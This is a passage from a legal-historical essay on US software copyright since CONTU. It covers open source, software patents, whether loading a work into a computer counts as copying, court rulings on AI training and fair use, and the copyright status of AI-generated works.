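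CONTU assumed that programmers rarely gave their work away outside research, but IBM's customers had formed a group called SHARE in the 1950s to exchange programs, and it had already built up a library of about 300. In 1999 Jackson also doubted that enough volunteers would write the many programs that Linux, a free operating system, needed to challenge Windows.

He was right about desktop computers, where Linux never came close to succeeding. It succeeded elsewhere, partly because many of the people writing it were paid. IBM said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Free software helped IBM sell computers and services, which was much the same reason it had once supported SHARE. Linux has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017, and Google built Android on it.

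### Patents arrive, then partly retreat

In 1978 CONTU thought few programs, if any, would qualify for patents. Three years later the Supreme Court voted five to four to allow a patent on a computer-controlled process for curing rubber. In 1998 the appeals court that hears patent cases approved a patent on a system for managing mutual funds, which encouraged patent applications for software with no connection to physical machinery. The economists James Bessen and Robert Hunt estimated that by the early 2000s the Patent Office was granting more than 20,000 software patents a year, about 15 per cent of all its patents.

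The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1992 that developers disagreed about whether software patents were desirable. A developer can infringe a patent without copying anything. Bessen and Hunt found that most software patents went to large manufacturing firms and only about 5 per cent to software publishers. This fits Hersey's forecast about large firms, although his forecast concerned copyright rather than patents.

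Patents also help explain the legal costs. In 2006 the maker of BlackBerry phones paid $612.5 million to settle a suit by NTP, which held patents on wireless email but sold no phones. Hersey had expected copyright to cause the expense, and the long cases over Lotus's menus and Google's use of Java partly support his forecast. But he had also counted the occasional patent among the existing protections he thought would be enough. His forecast was right in direction, but it is hard to measure because nobody has a reliable total for the cost of either kind of dispute.

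The Supreme Court made patents less threatening in 2006, when it ruled that a patent owner who wins an infringement suit does not automatically get an order blocking the infringing product. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it unanimously rejected patents on using a computer as a middleman in financial trades, because adding an ordinary computer to an abstract idea does not make the idea patentable. Examiners then rejected many more applications for software patents, but the courts continued to uphold patents on some technical improvements. New guidance from the Patent Office in 2019 made rejections less common again.

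### The missing comparison

The software industry grew enormously after 1980, but this does not show that CONTU's advice caused the growth. The number of independent firms was already rising quickly in the 1960s, when nobody knew whether a court would enforce copyright in a program. IBM's decision to price software separately also helped the industry grow, as did hardware prices, which fell by an average of 19 per cent a year between 1954 and 1984.

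A country with a different rule would be a useful comparison for testing CONTU's forecasts, but most countries also adopted copyright for software. The Canadian study that CONTU mentioned recommended against copyright, but Canada protected programs by copyright from 1988. Japan's industry ministry proposed a separate law with a shorter term but dropped the proposal under American pressure, and Japan amended its copyright statute to cover programs in 1985. A 1991 European Community directive required members to protect programs as literary works. A 1994 trade agreement extended the same rule to members of the World Trade Organization, for both source code and object code.

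The economist Fritz Machlup had described the same difficulty with patents in 1958, writing that no experiment could separate the effect of patent protection from everything else changing in the economy. Software is somewhat easier to study, because enforcement has varied even where statutes have not. Steinmueller observed that where protection was ineffective, competition among copyists seemed to drive prices down to the cost of copying. This supports CONTU's view that sellers of packaged software needed some protection against duplication. But it can't show whether they needed seventy-five years of protection, or whether the two to fourteen years that CONTU's own economists suggested would have produced just as many programs.

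## Is loading a work into a computer copying? From the 1960s to AI training

CONTU also had to decide what rights authors had when someone stored an ordinary work, such as a journal or a reference book, in a computer. Publishers thought users should need a licence at input, when the work went into the computer. Many users thought they should need one only at output, when the computer printed or displayed something a person could read. According to CONTU, this was the main disagreement about copyright in works stored on computers and the chief reason for the freeze in old section 117.

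### Input or output

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that many people shared each one. Publishers feared that a single stored copy of a reference book would serve every reader with a terminal, so they would sell one copy where they had once sold hundreds. They might find out who had loaded a book, because somebody had to type the text onto cards or tape, but they had little hope of counting what readers later looked up.

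Users replied that loading a text doesn't give anyone anything to read. A linguist might load fifty novels just to count the verbs, and no novelist would lose a sale. A researcher might load a thousand articles and find that only ten were useful. If she needed a licence to load them, she would have to find and pay the owners of all thousand before knowing whether the project would work.

In 1967 the House Judiciary Committee wrote that putting a text on cards or tape for a computer would infringe copyright unless it was fair use, but that merely scanning or manipulating the text inside the system would not. Permission to scan and manipulate helped users less than it seemed to, because they still needed the right to load the text first.

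Each side's rule suited the uses it had in mind. Charging at input makes sense if stored texts mostly replace printed copies, while charging at output makes sense if people mostly analyse the stored texts. But loading looks the same in both cases, and nobody in 1967 knew which use would be more common.

### A footnote and a concordance

CONTU decided that copyright applied at the input stage. It wrote that storing a work in a computer's memory was "merely one form of reproduction", so the copyright owner's existing rights covered it. The user could not escape liability by making only one copy or by giving people access for free. CONTU compared such a user to a public library that duplicated whole books to lend them. It also thought the word "input" had misled people, because the important point was that the machine now held a second copy.

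The House committee had written in its 1976 report on the Act that a work is not "fixed", and so not copied, when a computer's memory captures it only momentarily. CONTU answered in a footnote that this passage should be "regarded as incorrect" because the statute was unambiguous and nobody needed to consult the committee's explanation.

This was a poor answer, because Congress never defined the "more than transitory duration" for which a copy has to last. CONTU reasoned that works in storage are fixed because they "may be repeatedly reproduced", but that does not settle how long the storage has to last. The gap hardly matters for a database on a disk, where the copy may last for years, but it matters a good deal for working memory, which loses its contents when the machine is switched off.

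CONTU thought fair use would excuse loading a work into a computer to analyse its syntax or to prepare a concordance, an alphabetical list of the words in a text showing where each one occurs. Without a computer, such research would take a "prohibitive amount of human time and effort". A researcher would have to destroy the copy when the project ended, and would need permission to keep it for an archive or for later use.

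This was a sensible compromise, but it was only CONTU's opinion of how judges should apply fair use. Congress wrote neither the concordance example nor the duty to destroy the copy into the 1980 amendment.

### "Rightful possessor" becomes "owner"

On its own, CONTU's rule could have made customers infringers for running programs they had paid for. The new section 117 therefore allows a person to copy or adapt a program when doing so is an essential step in using it with a machine, and to make a backup.

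CONTU wanted to give this permission to any "rightful possessor" of a copy, but Congress gave it to the "owner" of a copy and did not explain the change. Software companies commonly told customers that they were only licensing the program and that the company still owned the copy. On that view, many people who had paid for software had no right under section 117 to run it and depended on their licence.

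This mattered to repairers and to people who bought software second-hand, but it made no practical difference to most customers, because the licence let them run the program.

Peak Computer maintained computers for businesses, including machines made by MAI Systems. To find a fault, a Peak technician switched on the customer's computer, which loaded MAI's operating system into working memory, and then read the error log. MAI's licences let customers run the software but not hand it to an outside repairer. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the technician had made a copy by switching on the machine. The judges cited CONTU's report, among other authorities, for the rule that loading is copying. They reasoned that the program stayed in memory long enough for the technician to read the log, so it was "fixed" in the legal sense. They also held that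 the customers were not "owners" of the software, so section 117 did not apply.

A computer manufacturer could now use copyright to stop independent repairers from working on its machines, even when nobody had taken a copy of the software away. Neither publishers nor users had argued about anything like this in the 1960s.

In 1998 Congress added an exception that lets the owner or lessee of a machine start it, or have someone else start it, for maintenance or repair, provided the machine lawfully contains the program. Nobody may use the resulting copy for anything else, and the repairer must destroy it immediately afterwards, normally by switching the machine off. By referring to the owner of the machine, Congress avoided the question of who owned the software. But Congress took five years to solve a problem that CONTU's original wording might well have prevented, and solved it only for repairs.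 It did not change the rule on working memory or the word "owner" in the main exemption.

That word decided a case about second-hand software in 2010. An architecture firm had bought an upgrade to AutoCAD, a drafting program, and agreed to destroy its old copies. Instead, it sold them to Timothy Vernor, who offered them on eBay, and AutoCAD's maker, Autodesk, objected. In *Vernor v. Autodesk*, the same appeals court held that a customer is a licensee, not an owner, if the software company calls the transaction a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the program, and imposes notable restrictions on its use. The firm met that description, so it had never owned the copies and could not pass ownership to Vernor. Anyone who bought a disc from him and installed it would infringe too.

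CONTU had noted that an outright sale normally ends the seller's control over a copy, while someone who leases a copy can keep control through the terms. It assumed private parties would negotiate those terms. But few AutoCAD customers negotiated anything, and the test in *Vernor* lets a company meet most of the conditions by writing them into its standard form. The appeals court in New York had taken a less formal approach in *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005). It treated a company as the owner of its copies of programs that a consultant had written for it, because the company had paid a substantial sum and could keep or discard the copies as it liked. That approach seems closer to what CONTU intended.

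### 1.2 seconds

The New York court also reopened the question that CONTU had dismissed in its footnote. Cablevision planned a service that would let cable customers record programmes on the company's equipment instead of on a box at home. The incoming stream would pass through temporary stores called buffers. No part of a programme would stay in any buffer for more than 1.2 seconds before new data replaced it. Cartoon Network and other programme owners sued.

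In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the court held that a work is fixed only if it is in a stable enough form and stays there for more than a transitory period. The buffers did not meet the second requirement. The judges explained that *MAI v. Peak* had not settled this point because nobody in that case had argued about duration. For the longer recordings, which customers requested and later played back, the court held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the copy.

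This reading fits the statute better than CONTU's because it gives some effect to the words about duration. Under the two cases, a program that stays in memory for some minutes while a technician works is a copy and 1.2 seconds of television is not, but no statute or Supreme Court decision sets a cutoff between them. The ruling on buffers helps AI developers little, because they usually store training texts for far longer than a second. In the main lawsuits over AI training, they have relied on fair use.

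### Ten million books, then twenty million

University libraries provided the first large test of copying for analysis. They had let Google scan their books and pooled the scans in HathiTrust, a shared digital library that held more than ten million works. A word search showed which books contained the word, on which pages, and how often, but none of the text unless the copyright owner had agreed. HathiTrust kept complete copies on servers at two sites, with backups.

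In 2014 the appeals court in New York held that this was fair use. Authors' groups argued that they might one day sell licences for searching books. The judges answered that a search index does not replace the book, so losing those licence fees did not count against fair use. The court also allowed libraries to give the full text to readers whose disabilities kept them from using print.

Google's own service went further by displaying snippets, each about an eighth of a page. Google had scanned more than twenty million books, kept the scans, and let the libraries download copies. A search showed at most three snippets from a book, and Google permanently withheld at least one snippet on each page and one page in ten. Researchers working for the authors searched for weeks and never recovered as much as 16 per cent of a book.

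Judge Pierre Leval, who had ruled against Texaco's photocopying as a trial judge, wrote the 2015 opinion and found fair use. He accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, but expected this mostly when a reader wanted a single fact, which copyright does not protect.

Both decisions reached an odd compromise between the two positions of the 1960s. Loading a work is still copying, as publishers wanted, but a court deciding whether the copying is fair looks mainly at the output, as users wanted. The judges also did not follow CONTU's view that the copy should be destroyed. They accepted that the libraries and Google kept their copies indefinitely, and asked instead whether those copies were secure. This was practical, because a search service that deleted its scans could not easily improve its index later, but it left valuable collections of digital books in place for uses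 the judges had not considered.

### Ross and the headnotes

Ross Intelligence made a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a question in plain language, and the program returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody can copyright. To teach the program which passages answered which questions, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for Westlaw, its own research service.

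According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* concerned 2,243 headnotes. The memos had followed the headnotes' wording so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. That wording went into the training questions, but customers saw only passages from the judges' opinions.

This at first looks similar to CONTU's concordance, because Ross used protected text to help a machine find things and the machine did not print the text, but Ross lost. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had originally left fair use for a jury, but he changed his mind in his second opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025).

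Ross relied on cases like *Sega v. Accolade*, in which judges had excused copying that was only a step towards a new product. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Bibas rejected the comparison for two reasons. The earlier cases concerned computer code, which has a function, and the copying in them was necessary to discover what a compatible product required, whereas Ross could have written its questions without the headnotes.

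Bibas pointed to harm in two markets, legal research and data for training AI. According to the American law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he considered it enough that the market for training data might develop, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. Harm to that market is open to the same circularity objection as Texaco's unpaid fees. The case for harm to the legal research market is much stronger, because Ross had advertised its service as a rival to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms had switched.

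The appeals court in Philadelphia affirmed on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and began by citing *Whelan*, her court's 1986 decision about dental-laboratory software, to support the idea that old copyright principles can handle new technology. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her conclusion that Ross's use was "minimally transformative at best". Courts call a use transformative when it adds something new or serves a different purpose. Training was an intermediate step, but towards a service that served the same purpose as Westlaw.

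The law professor Matthew Sag had already found the distinction from the book-scanning cases weak. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), he wrote that Bibas came closest to explaining it by pointing to the similarity between Ross's searches and Westlaw's. That similarity is a better reason than Sag allows, because Google's index did not compete with the books it indexed, whereas Ross used one finding aid to build another. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues instead that the court mishandled merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. This criticism has some force for headnotes, because their editors generally follow the judge's own language.

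It is unclear whether the ruling applies to generative AI, because Ross's program generated no text of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges specified that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning almost immediately.

### Claude, Llama and the pirated libraries

A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama produces new text. In training, a program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve later predictions. The finished model consists of these weights and does not need the training files to run, though it can memorize passages that appear often in them.

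In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on training AI on books. One of the cases concerned Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It intended to keep the files permanently in a central library, including books it decided not to use for training.

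Judge William Alsup considered the copies separately in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he found training to be fair use, but not building pirate libraries. He also considered scanning the purchased books fair, because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had owned. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, but they complained that it would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

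Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of almost half a million pirated books, and to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Because the company settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

Meta had also downloaded books from pirate collections, after exploring licences with publishers. Thirteen authors sued. Meta's expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than about fifty words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract their text. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative, so, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains, the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. Meta won because they had almost no evidence of that harm.

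But Chhabria thought authors with better evidence would often win. He accepted a theory called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could produce so many new romances that readers would buy fewer of the originals, even if no new book copied an old one. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because a child who learns to write cannot produce millions of books.

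Dilution is the hardest of these questions. Under the statute, courts must consider the effect of "the use" on the market for the work, which is broad enough to cover dilution. But copyright has never protected a novelist from rivals who read her books and write different ones, and it is not obvious why lawful competition should become a harm when there is a lot of it. Chhabria replies that the copying makes that volume possible. This is reasonable, but someone still has to measure the lost sales and show that they resulted from training on protected books. A model trained only on old books and licensed ones might dilute the romance market just as much. Much like Williams & Wilkins in 1973, the plaintiffs in this case had a plausible theory of harm but no way to measure it.

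In May 2025, a few weeks before the two rulings, the Copyright Office published an analysis concluding that a model's weights may themselves be a copy where the model has memorized a work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the Office found that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. Its scale ran from non-commercial research that does not reproduce the works to copying from pirate sources to generate competing material when licences were reasonably available. The Office also accepted dilution as a form of harm, while admitting that this was new, and recommended letting the market for licences develop without government intervention for now.

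### The cases still open

By December 2026 the Philadelphia court was the only appeals court that had ruled on AI training. In early November, Williams (2026) wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not settled the issue. In June the authors who lost to Meta had asked Chhabria for permission to appeal. They argued that judges had already reached different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

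The largest pending case combines suits by the New York Times, other news publishers and book authors against OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting copyright in 10.8 million works. The federal government supported OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

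OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats and found 24 outputs that repeated the publishers' text word for word, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000 chats. If the count is right, ordinary users seldom receive copies of articles. The count is weaker evidence of how much the model has memorized, since most users aren't trying to extract newspaper articles, and it doesn't measure dilution.

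Song lyrics are a harder case for developers because they are short, widely repeated online and easy to recognize. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that music publishers have asked a California judge to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing in October the judge seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as possible fair use. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In November, a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic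 And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Is training like making a concordance?

The technology companies' main argument is a modern version of the one users made in the 1960s. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from a trade association that filed a brief supporting OpenAI, describes training as "intermediate, non-expressive copying" to extract statistical patterns. The argument, which CONTU's linguist could also have made, is that developers do not copy books to show them to anyone.

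| | CONTU's concordance | Google Books | Training a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works copied | one, or a few | more than 20 million books | often millions of books, plus web pages |
| Who copies | a researcher | a company, with libraries | usually a company |
| What the machine extracts | where each word occurs | where each word occurs | patterns in how writers choose and arrange words |
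| What people receive | an index | page references and snippets | new text, and occasionally old passages |
| The stored copy afterwards | destroyed | kept | often kept for later models |
| Risk to sales of the originals | very small | small | disputed |

The copying itself is quite similar in both cases. A machine goes through the whole text, and the person running it may never read a page. Training also passes CONTU's test of saving a prohibitive amount of human effort, since nobody could read millions of books, but it passes so easily that the test is of little use. In 1978 the cost of computing and typing kept such projects small, so CONTU did not need to consider what would happen if someone analysed nearly everything in print.

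The comparison is weakest on output. A concordance of a poet's work is no substitute for the poems, but a language model can write new ones. The Copyright Office rejected the label "non-expressive" for a similar reason, arguing that models learn how authors select and arrange words over whole documents, which is close to what copyright protects. CCIA's best reply is that a style or a pattern is not protected expression, and that people may use what they learn from reading. This is correct, but it addresses only what the model learned and leaves the effect on the market for the originals unresolved.

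A concordance can preserve more of the original work than CONTU assumed. If it records the exact position of every word, a patient reader could put the words back in order and recover the whole poem. This does no harm, because it is easier to get the book from a library. Memorization in a language model raises the same issue, but a user may be able to recover a passage by typing a request, and the developer may not know in advance which passages the model can reproduce.

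CONTU's duty to destroy the copy would also have less effect with a language model. When a scholar erases the poems after printing her concordance, nothing left in the machine could replace them, but a model keeps everything it learned from its training files after the developer erases them, including any passages it memorized. Erasing the files would still stop the developer from using them to train its next model without asking again, which is presumably why CONTU required permission for "future use". Alsup cared much more about where Anthropic's files came from than about how long the company kept them.

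Suppose a graduate student loads a living poet's 300 poems into a computer, trains a small model on them to study how the poet's rhythm changed with age, publishes her findings and deletes both the poems and the model. CONTU would almost certainly have called this fair. Now suppose she instead keeps the model and sells it to a greeting-card company that wants verses in the poet's style. She loaded the poems in the same way, and she may not have known at the time what she would do with the model. The publishers of the 1960s wanted her to ask permission before loading the poems, because loading was the only step they could observe. Under present law she may load them without permission and defend the copying later if challenged, and a court would judge it partly by what she did with the model.

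## Works made by computers: a question judged too speculative in 1978

A company that prints a model's verses on greeting cards may also want to stop rivals from reprinting them, but copyright can help only if the verses have an author. The Copyright Office raised this problem in the Register's annual report for 1965, in a passage CONTU later quoted. The "crucial question" was whether a person had basically created the work, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or a machine had conceived and carried out the expression. According to *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports*, by Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, Barbara Ringer, who then ran the Office's Examining Division, warned that the Office could not refuse a work merely because someone had used a computer to make it.

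### The inert instrument

In a short chapter on the subject, CONTU described the computer as "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that works only when a person starts it and does "only what it is directed to do". CONTU reasoned that the computer contributed no authorship, because anything it produced came from the stored data, the program's instructions and the user's decisions.

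The ordinary test of originality applied to what the person did. Judges had required only that an author contribute something "recognizably 'his own'", however poor. A computed economic forecast could pass, but "2 + 2 = 4" would fail whether it was produced by computer or by hand. CONTU thought the author was obviously the person who used the computer. The programmer had no claim to authorship of the result, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation of the novel.

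The two comparisons are less alike than CONTU assumed. A typist chooses every letter on the page, but a photographer in a busy street does not choose the faces of passers-by. In 1884 the Supreme Court considered the argument that a camera, not a person, makes a photograph. It upheld copyright in photographs so far as they represent the photographer's "original intellectual conceptions".

One of CONTU's own examples, programs that select notes and arrange them into a composition, fits the description even less well. If such a program chooses notes at random within certain rules, the programmer has directed the procedure but not the tune. The Copyright Office already registered computer music only if the applicant had controlled its production enough to count as the author.

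### McCarthy's letter

CONTU wrote that artificial intelligence able to create works independently had "not yet come to pass", and that someone had suggested the prospect was "too speculative to consider at this time". A footnote cites a February 1978 letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s.

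The footnote doesn't quote the letter or give McCarthy's reasons. He may have thought that creative machines were decades away, which would justify leaving the subject alone. Or he may have thought that they might come soon but nobody could yet work out the legal consequences, which would be a reason to watch the subject closely. Mostly IP History's list of witnesses does not include McCarthy, so the commissioners apparently never questioned him at a public meeting.

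CONTU named three other experts whose comments supported its approach: the composer Milton Babbitt, the computer artist Kenneth Knowlton of Bell Laboratories, and Joseph Weizenbaum, whose warnings about computers had impressed Hersey. Babbitt and Knowlton presumably saw the machines they worked with as instruments. The three were reasonable people to ask about computer art in 1978, but poorly suited to testing whether the description would last.

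The commissioners admitted that nobody could predict how computers would change the creation of works, and advised Congress and the Copyright Office to "continuously monitor" the subject. They set no date for a review and did not say what evidence would justify a new law. The Office helped host a conference on AI in 1991 but did not begin a full public inquiry until 2023, when people were already applying to register AI-generated pictures.

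### The rule and the forecast

In its chapter, CONTU gave the rule that copyright requires "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced". It also forecast that computers would do only what people direct them to do, but stated this as a fact about computers.

The forecast is still true in a narrow sense, because a computer running an AI model carries out its instructions exactly. But nobody has written instructions that determine the result. The Copyright Office's 2023 registration guidance gives the example of a person who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can expect a poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the system determines the rhymes, words and structure.

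The rule survived because it concerns what a person contributed. CONTU had written that eligibility did not depend on "the device or devices used", so the Office could apply the same test to an image generator without asking Congress to change the law.

In 1978, CONTU's rule and its forecast together meant that almost every original work made with a computer had the user as its author. Now that the forecast has failed, the same rule leaves many pictures and texts with no author. CONTU's finding that "no special problem exists" was therefore wrong in the long run, even though the rule was sound.

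### Britain names an author

In 1977, a British government committee had reached conclusions much like CONTU's. But in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Parliament legislated for works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts fifty years. The law was meant to let a weather service, for example, stop a newspaper from copying a forecast that the service's computer wrote without anyone composing the text.

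When someone uses an image generator, it is less clear whether the arrangements are made by the customer who typed the request or the company that built the system. In 2006 a High Court judge decided that the programmer of a video game about pool, not the player, had made the arrangements for its pictures. A player contributes much less to a picture than someone who describes a scene, so the ruling gives limited guidance. Blaszczyk (2023), in *Contradictions of Computer-Generated Works' Protection*, found no other case that had cited the provision, and doubted that the 2006 ruling needed to.

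The provision also seems to contradict the rest of the Act, which protects only original works. Courts now ask whether a work is the "author's own intellectual creation" and shows a personal touch, which is hardly possible without a human author. British courts adopted this test from European law well after 1988, but Blaszczyk argues that even the older English test required a work to originate from an author. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a court would probably find some meaning for section 9(3), because Parliament must have intended it to do something, but nobody knows what that meaning would be.

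The government kept the provision in 2022 because it had no evidence of harm, then proposed removing it in March 2026 because it had little evidence of use or benefit. The evidence had hardly changed, but the government now expected evidence of benefit before it would keep the provision. That is the better approach, because copyright restricts everyone except its owner and should achieve something in return.

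In the UK government's online survey, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant question opposed keeping the protection. This figure needs some caution, because most responses to the consultation came from the creative industries and many people used template letters. The AI companies' lack of interest is more persuasive. OpenAI told the government that removing the protection would not affect it, since it claims no copyright in its systems' output. The government also noted that the United States and China attract more AI investment without such a provision, although the three countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove much.

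Removing section 9(3) would not affect works that people make with AI as a tool, and AI-generated recordings and films would keep the separate protection that British law gives to any recording or film. Some respondents suggested replacing the section with a shorter right, lasting two to ten years. The government preferred removal, but said it would keep monitoring how people used the provision. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, which are also largely untested.

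Parliament's attempt to plan ahead probably did little harm, but it did not provide certainty, which is the main reason to legislate early. When machines that could write and draw arrived, lawyers still had to guess who owned what they produced.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

In May 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture "autonomously". The Office refused, and Thaler sued.

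The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Judge Millett pointed out that the 1976 Act bases the length of copyright on the author's life, lets a widow or children inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. It refers to machines only as tools. She did not treat any one of these as a requirement for authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, could be authors even when the law did not let them own property. But she thought that the provisions, taken together, made sense only if an author was a human being. Companies can own works that their employees create because the Act says the company is "considered" the author.

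Millett also quoted CONTU's passage about the inert instrument as evidence of what "author" meant when Congress passed the 1976 Act, although the report containing it was published two years later. She therefore cited summaries of CONTU's meetings in 1975 and 1976, at which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author. This is weak evidence because the meetings were about other subjects, but the wording of the statute is enough to support the decision without it.

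For this purpose, CONTU's description of computers only had to show what people believed in the 1970s, whether or not it was accurate in 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) made the related point that the description may no longer be correct, but that changing the rule is a matter for Congress.

Thaler argued that the rule would discourage creative work. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people can still own what they make with AI's help. She accepted that someone might one day build a machine that does respond, and mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, but said Congress and the Copyright Office would have "time enough" to deal with that when it happened. CONTU had postponed the question in much the same way in 1978, though Millett had a better reason, because a court has to decide only the case before it.

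The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026) reported. The refusal left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the appeals court to consider. He had insisted from the start that no person created the picture, so his case did not settle how much a person has to do for a work made with a computer to qualify for copyright.

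### Prompts, drawings and edits

The Copyright Office had answered this question in a January 2025 report. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material* explains that the Office distinguished AI that assists a person from AI that acts as a "stand in" for human creativity. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not make the user an author. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, and each may include things the user never mentioned. The Office took the same view of detailed prompts and of prompts that users revised repeatedly.

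A person can still own part of the result in several ways. A baker who wants a poster for her shop could use an image generator as follows:

| How she makes the poster | US Copyright Office's view | British law while section 9(3) remains |
|---|---|---|
| Types one prompt and prints the result | no copyright in the picture | perhaps protected, but the owner is uncertain |
| Revises the prompt hundreds of times and picks a favourite | no copyright in the picture | protected, perhaps as an ordinary work |
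| Draws a loaf and has the system colour it | copyright in whatever is still visible of her drawing | ordinary copyright in her drawing |
| Arranges several generated pictures around her own text | copyright in the text, and in the arrangement if it is creative enough | the same, and perhaps copyright in each picture |

The Office recommended no new legislation. It saw no need for a further incentive to produce AI-generated material, and feared that large amounts of it would make human work harder to find. The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the systems generally available at the time, so the conclusion could change if users gain closer control. CONTU had been less careful, because it did not limit its description of the computer to the machines of its time.

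### 624 prompts

Jason Allen is testing the Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he made the picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney and won an art contest at the Colorado State Fair. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney generated four pictures each time. Allen chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

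The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying picture. He refused because he wanted copyright in the whole work. He also declined to give the Office his prompts and described them only in general terms.

The U.S. Copyright Office compares Allen to a customer who tells an artist what to paint. It cites the cases of a woman who told programmers what her company needed and a builder who gave a draughtsman a rough sketch of a floor plan. Neither became an author of the finished work. But a man who gave a printer detailed instructions for combining several maps could be the author of the result, because the printer's work was mechanical. The Office argues that Midjourney differs from the printer because its training data and the random "noise" it starts from determine most of what appears in the picture.

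Allen has gone back to CONTU's comparison with the camera. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, he complains of a double standard in which photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part or the camera produces something unexpected, while the Office expects AI users to control the expression precisely.

On the Office's evidence, Allen seems to have the weaker case for owning the whole picture. He has a point about consistency, because hardly anyone asks a person with a holiday snapshot to prove creative control. But a photographer at least chooses where to stand, what to include and when to press the button, and the camera records what is there. Hard work alone does not earn an American copyright, and Allen's 624 attempts, though impressive, also suggest that he could not tell Midjourney exactly what to draw.

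A Chinese court took a different view in *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, protecting an AI-generated image because the user had determined some of its details through his prompts. Allen's case was still pending before the American judge on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

Claims based on editing have been more successful. The Office has registered thousands of works made partly with AI. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* mentions one from 2025, an image by the creator of the AI tool Invoke, which the Office agreed had enough human authorship. No court has yet decided how much editing is enough.

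The Office also depends on applicants to admit that they used AI. It once registered a comic book before learning that Midjourney had made the pictures, and then replaced the registration with one covering the text and layout. Allen's application did not mention Midjourney either, and the Office found out because his prize had been in the national news.

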